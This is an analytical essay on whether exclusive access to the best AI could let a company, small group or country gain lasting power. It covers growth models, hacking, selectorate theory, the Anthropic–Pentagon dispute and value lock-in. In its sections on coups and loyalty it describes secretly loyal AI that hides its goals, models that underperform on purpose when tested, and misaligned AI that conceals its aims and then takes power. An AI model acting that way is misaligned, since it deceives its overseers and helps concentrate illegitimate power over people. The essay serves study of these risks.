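Countries that trade share in each other's growth, so a leader has to compete with trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stood alone against everyone else, the equation with the same k would put its share at 10% by t = 100. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, and cites Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. An eightfold gain relative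 to everyone else would give the United States about 70% and China about two-thirds. But Britain started at 1% and took four centuries, so its rise is weak evidence about a country that starts at 25%.

A bloc could start gaining share sooner, because the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of the world's output. But a bare majority grows very slowly. In the equation, a bloc that starts with 50.5% of output has only 52% at t = 150, when the leader that started with 60% has 86%.

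No country makes everything it needs, either. Making advanced chips takes dozens of steps in different countries, and an American economy cut off from the Dutch company that makes the best chip-printing machines would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still produce most of the world's output, and an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms. But Davidson assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. A supplier with a monopoly could hurt the leader more than it hurts itself, especially if it can wait a few months and deal with the second-best AI developer instead.

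Davidson takes copying most seriously. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies others had invented. In AI, DeepSeek-R1 built on American training methods, and OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can also learn from a robot by taking it apart.

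AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because their models would be most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, an American AI shows German workers how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they build, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Each sale helps foreigners learn to make the product themselves, but the seller has no reason to weigh this against its profit.

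Copying may be too slow to matter if the copiers have no comparable AI. Suppose the leader's technology advances at a hundred times the ordinary speed and foreign engineers need six months to copy a product. In that time, the leader makes the equivalent of 50 years of progress. Leaks would also stop as AI replaced the people who might pass on secrets. But if German companies can buy access to the leader's model, or to one a few months older, they can copy faster too. And if AI progress levels off with years of factory and robot building still to come, followers will have equally good AI for most of the race.

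The economic route therefore depends heavily on exclusive access. A leader that sells its best AI gives others the means to keep up, but keeping it exclusive means giving up an enormous amount of trade.

Members of a successful bloc might also later use the same strategy against each other. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson finds two replies convincing: a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply works only if the government still has more power than the companies or officials who control the AI.

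Davidson concludes that the leading country, or a bloc around it, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to block copying. The most likely case is a group of democracies that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power at home might also make this effort, since it could use obedient AI to run the government and block sales. Davidson expects a lot of copying without such an effort.

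Countries could also grow by expanding into space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If they divided the solar system in proportion to their economies, no country's share of world output would rise, but a temporary leader might make its position permanent. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60% of output might end up with more than 90%. Davidson leaves open which scenario is more likely.

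### A single company

An appendix to the essay is about whether one company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps gained by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have nearly all of the world's capacity for intellectual work, but few factories or robots.

Davidson assumes the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its physical capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Davidson later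 added that the calculation should start from the more powerful AI that exists just after an intelligence explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible. Davidson still concludes that a company could outgrow the world but probably won't.

A company is better placed than a country to refuse sales that would help its competitors, because it can decide as a unit, whereas a government has to restrain many businesses that all want to sell.

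Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used a similar calculation in a contribution to Katja Grace's guide to argue that a small group is unlikely to get a decisive strategic advantage. New technologies usually spread worldwide because their owners gain most by selling them widely. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The leading developers have grown a lot since 2014, so they would need a smaller jump. If world output is $100 trillion, a company that spends $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annualised revenue, would need a jump of about 1,500-fold to match it, which is still far more than any measured productivity gain.

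A reader of the guide objected that a group might not need to exceed the whole world economy if it could overpower a crucial part, such as the armies of the major countries. Christiano answered that it was more likely that governments would use force to confiscate a dominant company's assets.

### Military force

Davidson deliberately leaves war out of the calculation. A country with a much larger economy could buy better weapons, but its rivals might attack before it had them.

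The discussion below KatjaGrace's guide considers the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire in the sixteenth century with a few hundred men and better technology. Critics pointed out that European diseases killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written about AI takeover, replied that an AI could likewise win by advising one human faction against another. If so, the example supports the narrower claim that a technological lead can be decisive for someone who also finds allies.

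The other test is the period after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. One reader thought it could have used them to dominate the world. Another doubted it, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found it hard to do so. The United States did not try, and its monopoly ended in 1949.

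Nuclear weapons protect countries from much stronger ones. A state that can retaliate can inflict unbearable losses on a far richer attacker, which is why the size of the American economy gives the United States so little control over Russia or North Korea. As long as this remains true, a country's economy could outgrow all others without giving it a decisive strategic advantage. Very advanced technology might one day let one side prevent retaliation, but this is speculative because nobody has such weapons, and a rival who saw them coming would have a strong reason to act first.

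### Hacking

A lead in hacking, like the one Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, takes effect sooner because it requires neither factories nor soldiers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generally expect AI to change society slowly, but they make an exception for hacking. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they observe that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

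Narayanan and Kapoor put their hopes in defence. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding software flaws. Defenders gained more than attackers in the long run because they had the same tools and knew their own systems better. For a while during the transition, though, teenagers could take down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

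This precedent is a poor guide to exclusive access, because attackers and defenders both had the older tools. A holder of exclusive access could attack with an AI that the defenders lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the best models are at most a few months ahead of widely available ones, but that estimate covers only released models.

A successful cyberattack does not by itself give the attacker control over people. A hacker can steal secrets, extort money or shut down services, but the victims can disconnect machines, restore backups and retaliate. To rule people for long, an attacker needs police, soldiers or officials who can make them obey after the attack.

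### Political influence

A holder might gain power without defeating anyone if politicians and officials come to depend on it. In Davidson's account of the single company, the company lobbies for favourable rules, fights competition cases in court and tries to make the government over-reliant on its services. It can then warn that any interference would damage the whole economy. The warning is persuasive only if no competitor can supply similar services, so this kind of influence depends on exclusive access.

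The Commerce Department's June order shows how far the leading companies are from that position, since a government that depended on Anthropic's best models could hardly have forced their withdrawal. But Anthropic had close competitors and had only just released the models, so we can't infer from this episode how a government would treat a company whose AI had run the country's tax collection or air defence for years.

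Better advice might also help a holder, for instance if its AI could predict how voters, courts or foreign governments would react. But Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) repeats their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that, unlike in chess, huge amounts of calculation add little to forecasting once a skilled team has good data and simple tools. They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on the models that developers keep to themselves.

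### Slow adoption and other bottlenecks

An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), makes the general case for doubting that a lead in AI brings power. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations adopt the products and reorganise their work around them, with each step subject to its own speed limit.

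In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that many of the limits lie outside the AI. An AI that improves its own design still has to wait for regulators, customers and builders. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

The evidence from 2026 fits that expectation so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discusses Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis and, by their account, accepts the economic part of it. In May, US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that looked easy to automate. AI capability was also rising fast, as AI's mathematical proofs and METR's estimate show, but a company that still needs investors to pay for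 most of its chips is nowhere near outgrowing the world economy.

However, accelerating growth also looks ordinary at first. In the worked example, the leader's share rises by nine points in the first hundred units of time and by 29 in the next 65. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore evidence that a takeover of the economy is not already under way, but only weak evidence that one could not come later.

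In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide had argued that the framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because the outside limits would remain. Narayanan still thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

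*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that people often accept together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly against the third. Someone could accept the first two and still expect the holder of a superintelligence to be delayed for years by requirements such as building permits.

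The bottlenecks matter most for economic power, which takes factories, workers and customers. They matter less for research inside the holder's own company, such as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, and least for hacking. Political influence falls in between, since officials must adopt a company's AI before they can depend on it.

### Rivals who react in time

Others will respond as a holder builds up its power. Governments already describe AI as a contest for supremacy. President Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the United States and the West must keep control over the direction of AI because it is unlike earlier technologies. A government that believes this has a reason to sabotage a foreign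 holder or take over a domestic one before its lead becomes decisive.

According to KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, large powers that foresee an intelligence explosion may want to monitor the projects involved or take control of them. They could watch very large projects fairly easily but might miss a small, secret one. Frontier AI currently needs enormous data centres, which makes monitoring easier. The large powers may also fail to see the danger, for instance if companies and academics resist the idea that their research is dangerous.

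How much warning rivals get depends on how the leader turns its lead into power. Nobody could hide a stock of factories and robots that doubled every month, and rivals would have time to cut off materials or threaten war. But they might learn of a research lead only when the holder used it. If research is accelerating, even a close rival that waits for proof may act too late. A rival that acts on suspicion, however, may start a conflict over a lead that would never have mattered.

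### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of expert opinion on this. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their ratings.

Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, the fourth-highest score. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. The experts estimated an 18.0% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that power centralisation would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to 11%, making it one of only five risks that stayed above 10%. The estimate for competition between developers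 fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. One participant said the risk of power centralisation persists because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

Among the experts, 23.5% named power centralisation as one of the three risks that worried them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks came higher, at 26.8%. The whole panel could answer this question, whereas experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

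Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that somebody will take over the world. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and they counted as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so an expert could expect a "catastrophe" without expecting anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The survey does show that concern about concentrated power is not limited to the few people who write about takeover scenarios, but is much more widespread. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for preventing AI harms to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, which are also the most likely to have exclusive access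 to the most capable systems.

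## Who the holder is, and whose cooperation the holder still needs

Saying that a company or a country has the best AI leaves open who decides how to use it. In a company that may be the chief executive and a few senior colleagues, and in a government a president, a minister and some officials. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) lists AI companies themselves as a risk, alongside several kinds of government. The companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them. In Amodei's view, they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Even leaders with a state behind them have always needed many other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse.

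### Why leaders need supporters

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) builds a theory on this dependence. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power, that nobody can do so alone, and that supporters leave if their rewards are too small. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a dictatorship the coalition might be a few generals, security chiefs and rich businesspeople, while in a democracy it is millions of voters. The theory also applies to companies, where the coalition might include the board, the main investors and some hard-to-replace engineers.

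Selectorate theory gives a price for loyalty. Let R be the leader's revenue, S the size of the selectorate and W the size of the winning coalition. A supporter who defects to a challenger can hope for a coalition member's share, R/W. But the challenger needs only W people out of S, so the defector's chance of being one of them is W/S. The expected gain from defecting is therefore

(R/W) × (W/S) = R/S

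The leader has to pay each of the W supporters slightly more than this, and can keep almost

R − W × (R/S) = R × (1 − W/S)

Suppose revenue is $100 million and the selectorate has 1,000 members. A coalition of 500 costs the leader $50 million, a coalition of 100 costs $10 million, and a coalition of 10 costs $1 million. Each supporter gets about $100,000 in every case, so the leader gains by needing fewer of them. When the coalition is very large, the leader can win support more cheaply with things everyone can use, such as roads and schools, than with private payments. The theory thus explains why democracies tend to treat their citizens better.

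The leader also gains when supporters are easy to replace. A leader who needs 100 supporters can pay them little if 900 other people could do their job. If nobody else could, W/S is 1 and the supporters can demand all the revenue. Stalin's subordinates were more submissive than the tsars' because Stalin could promote anyone, while the tsars had to choose senior officials from the aristocracy.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of small coalitions often have power of their own, which they keep when the leader falls. This makes them harder to control than the formula implies. The owner of the data centres that run a government's AI would be such a supporter.

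People outside the selectorate matter too. Soldiers may have no say in who rules, but they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Taxpayers can rebel or produce less if the ruler takes too much.

### The claim that AI could replace them

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, but sufficiently advanced AI could do all these people's work. Leaders have to keep earning people's loyalty, whereas a developer could build AI that always obeys one person. Someone with enough of this AI could seize a country without persuading anyone to help, and could later discard any allies who had helped.

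The argument concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and would control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, Forethought estimates that a leading developer could run between one and ten billion copies. Each would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem used about 10,000 agents at once, a hundred-thousandth of the lower estimate, although the company could presumably have run more.

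In selectorate theory, the winning coalition is the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. AI would shrink that coalition and provide an enormous pool of replacements for the people still in it. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, the ruler would also depend less on taxpayers.

A leader who replaced people with AI would not have to worry about them refusing orders. Mature democracies have few military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The danger of a coup could grow well before AI replaced the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. A regime that needed no human supporters might also be unusually hard to remove.

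### How access narrows inside a developer

Forethought gives two reasons why the number of people who can use the best AI may shrink, even within a company that has exclusive access.

A developer may restrict access to its models as they become more dangerous. In 2025, employees could still use versions with few safety limits, but if a model could design weapons, the developer would have good reason to restrict employees too. Executives, however, have a lot of power over their companies and could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access for themselves, for instance by arguing that it makes them more productive. They can also influence how much computing power goes to their own projects. A head of state could demand the same kind of access on national security grounds.

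The company also has to share its best models with its researchers, who use them to build the next ones. If AI takes over that work, the company will no longer have to give many people access, and a few executives could direct the whole research effort themselves.

The people who still have access might hide how capable the AI is. When Davidson and colleagues wrote about this risk, developers did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. With fewer employees involved, fewer people could report that capabilities were being hidden. A model loyal to an executive could underperform on purpose when outsiders tested it.

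By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to their strongest models, and Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research and development, while people still led the rest. But there is no public evidence that executives at either company have a model that their own researchers cannot use. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about the unreleased models in November, so the models were still fairly widely known. Developers' security measures against spies and leaks could change this by limiting how many people know about a model, which would make the secret harder to steal but also harder to expose.

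### Loyalty and access

Exclusive access is one of three risk factors that Forethought identifies. The other two concern whom the AI obeys.

An AI system is openly loyal to a leader if it puts that person's orders above the law or the institution it works for, and others can know this. This doesn't require a technical lead, because a president could fill the government with AI that is no better than anyone else's, as long as it obeys the president. Open loyalty could also arise because the AI's priorities were left vague. In one of the report's scenarios, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.

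A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. That person could be outside the chain of command, such as an executive at the company that built the system. Researchers have already trained models to hide their true goals, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect more advanced AI to hide its loyalties better, but they also expect detection methods to improve, so it is unclear whether detection will keep up with concealment.

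Both kinds of loyalty become most dangerous once important institutions rely on the AI. Exclusive access could matter earlier, because the holder can use the AI for research, hacking or political strategy without anyone else adopting it. A model can also be exclusive without being loyal to anyone in particular, if it would obey whoever was allowed to use it.

Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access each make the others easier to achieve. An executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on, without any human employee taking part. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could get better advice on how to have loyal systems adopted, and could hide a secret loyalty from auditors whose AI is weaker. Secret loyalty can in turn create exclusive access. If a model sold to the public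 gives one person its full ability and everyone else a little less, or gives that person's opponents misleading advice, only that person has the best AI, even though everyone appears to be using it.

### Remaining obstacles

AI models sometimes refuse orders, as people do. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Such refusals constrain customers more than the developer, which can retrain the model or use a version without the restrictions. They would stop a holder only if the holder needed other people to do the retraining and those people were unwilling. Once AI can do the retraining, that protection disappears too, unless the AI refuses to weaken its successor's restrictions.

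The AI might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A would-be ruler would have good reason not to rely on an obviously misaligned model, but might rely on one that hid its aims. Davidson and colleagues think a coup with such a model could succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. Misalignment might therefore frustrate the holder's plans without protecting anyone else.

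AI also needs data centres, and people still build, repair and supply them. Selectorate theory implies that a hundred irreplaceable technicians would have great bargaining power, perhaps more than ten thousand replaceable soldiers. But to use it, they would have to know what the holder was doing and act together. A technician who replaces faulty chips can't easily tell whether the machines are being used to design a medicine or plan a coup. Cloud providers and electricity companies are better placed to act, since a few of their managers could cut off a whole data centre.

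A board has the legal authority to dismiss an executive, but it may need the staff's support to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, and Altman returned. The company could not function without its staff, but if AI had been doing most of their work, their threat would have put much less pressure on the board. Whether this would have helped the board or Altman depends on which of them controlled the AI.

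### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The hardest case so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, each of which saw the other's control over AI as the danger. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's contract terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

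In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

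The fullest public record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, Hegseth accuses Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Trump and Hegseth argued that such decisions belong to the president and the officials he appoints, not to unelected executives. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the military would have had to call the company in real time to get them. Michael also feared hidden biases or backdoors in Claude, a concern close to the fear of secret loyalty. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which supports the government, objects more generally to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. According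 to the local radio station WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Anthropic's two limits also concern watching citizens and using force, which have so far required governments to rely on large numbers of people who might refuse. Amodei's January essay had called for firm limits on both to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

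Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims, but a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government. The last column of the table draws on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
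|---|---|---|
| The law | Covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Covers manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| The company's motive | The law is aimed at hostile actors, and the government had no real basis for calling Anthropic one | Irrelevant, even if Anthropic's intentions are noble |
| Control over Claude | Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it | Anthropic shapes each new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions |
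| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | The government had to offer one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | The court set the label aside | The label stands |

The two rulings can coexist because the laws differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted, and they considered different kinds of control. Lin considered the copy of Claude that the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic limited only through promises in a contract. The appeals court considered the next version. It also noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain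 risk label on Anthropic*. Access to the next version matters more for a lead in AI, because a customer that cannot get new versions soon falls behind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

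Fortune (2026) reports that the government's lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If the Pentagon can't detect a hidden loyalty in Claude, it can't rule one out in the replacement either. Lin found that this left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

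Each side had reason to worry about the other's power. A company that could switch off an army's AI in the middle of an operation would have power over the state, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could. A government that can use AI for anything lawful is restrained only by the law, which may be out of date. Both dangers were smaller than they could have been, because Anthropic did not have exclusive access. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. A sole supplier would have had much more power over the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act against it.

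The government became more interested in Anthropic when the company had a model that others lacked. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after the formal designation. By mid-April, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin's temporary block on the government-wide ban during the case may have made this easier, but no court order required any agency to use the model.

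Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, although their employers compete with Anthropic and could gain from its exclusion. They did not stop the government, but they show that a supplier's staff may object to work their employer is willing to do. A company that had replaced its staff with obedient AI would not face that objection.

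Courts could restrain the government, but they were slow. Lin's full ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeals could still take years, while leads in AI have so far lasted months.

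## Entrenchment and lock-in: could the position be made permanent?

A holder that expects to lead for only a few months has a reason to use that time to make its position harder to lose. Rulers throughout history have tried to entrench their power, and none has done so permanently. Several writers think AI could make that possible.

### Incumbency, entrenchment, path dependence and lock-in

An incumbent holds a position and whatever advantages come with it. In April 2026 Anthropic was the incumbent in AI hacking because it had the best model. By August it shared that position with OpenAI.

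An incumbent entrenches itself when it uses its current advantages to lower the chance of losing its position later. In the Great Terror of 1936 to 1938, Stalin's regime killed around a million people and purged the Communist Party of opposition. The purge helped him stay in power until his death in 1953, but his successors greatly reduced the killing.

Path dependence is the influence of earlier events that could easily have gone another way. It can occur without a ruler or a plan. Britain's railway companies fought over track width, or gauge, until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) adds that the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. Trains still run on the gauge chosen in 1846, although the politicians who chose it no longer have any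 power over the railways.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as an event that removes most of the uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. Human extinction is one example. Another is independent groups setting off to settle space in different directions, after which they can never again act together.

They worry most about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and none is likely to adopt any others. They count this as lock-in even if it eventually ends, as long as it lasts for millions of years.

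Others define lock-in differently. The research group Formation Research calls any feature of the world locked in if it stays stable for a long time, which makes the Great Wall of China an example. The philosopher Toby Ord requires that key aspects of civilisation be almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because whether a change is possible depends on who might make it. For example, a population designed to dislike a certain reform would be able to carry it out but would never choose to.

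The philosopher William MacAskill thinks their definition is the best available. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that a society can keep changing after its general course is set. If either the United States or China dominated the world after superintelligence arrived, its government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect everything that followed. He also accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from strong path dependence, because uncertainty can shrink by any amount.

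### The argument that lock-in is possible

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI costs no more than human labour, but they don't assume that anyone has superintelligence. They stress that they are arguing that such lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and they say little about whether anyone would want such an institution.

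They first argue that an institution could store a whole mind, either an AI that had studied its founders' views in detail or a digital copy of a founder's brain, and ask it new questions. A constitution or a holy book, by contrast, records only a small part of what its writers believed, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined.

Digital copies also need not decay. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of being damaged before the next inspection. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, it loses the record 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it loses the record 0.001% of the time. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart to prevent a single event, such as a meteor strike, from destroying all five. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could then destroy them all.

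The institution also needs AI that faithfully pursues the stored values. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a would-be permanent regime faces an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. Human-level AI would be enough, and the regime could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could forbid everyone else to build faster systems. It might also accept an AI that shared most of its founders' values, since the alternative is to hand power to successive generations who might share fewer of them.

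Even a faithful AI's values might drift as it learned, because they may be mixed up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be. The institution could reset its AI systems often and have other systems that had learned less check their work. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and take a majority vote. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

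A vote only removes random drift, however. If a new argument persuades every copy, voting won't correct the change. The institution could look for arguments that have this effect and keep its AI away from them. It could even ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new questions arose. Complete stagnation would make a regime much easier to keep stable, though the regime might then never develop the technology to leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

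The last premise concerns threats from outside the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that it already has "uncontested military and economic dominance", so they skip the question of whether a lead becomes power, which looked like the hardest step. They think the institution could keep that dominance. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and an AI civilisation would be safer from them than a human one because it needs no crops. Loyal AI systems could far outnumber the institution's opponents and, in the extreme case, each person could have an AI system watching them around the clock.

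That extreme would have been unaffordable when they wrote. They estimate that chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, which is within the range they give for a single decade, the cost would be about 7% of today's output. They also doubt that a regime would need so much surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

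The regime might also have to stop others from building better AI. A system may be unable to supervise a much more capable one, so the regime would have to stay at the frontier or ban anything more capable than its own models. It would then have to maintain exclusive access for as long as it wanted to rule, not just until it had won power.

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain about faithful AI and drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability in those areas, but they cannot rule out every source of change. They are most confident about stability in a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because such a society could stagnate. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, barring encounters with aliens.

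### What ended earlier regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about permanent tyranny in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), before anyone connected it closely with AI. In a summary for Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If by accident, a future dictator could learn from past mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* lists what has brought governments down: foreigners, the deaths of rulers, new technologies and values, and revolt.

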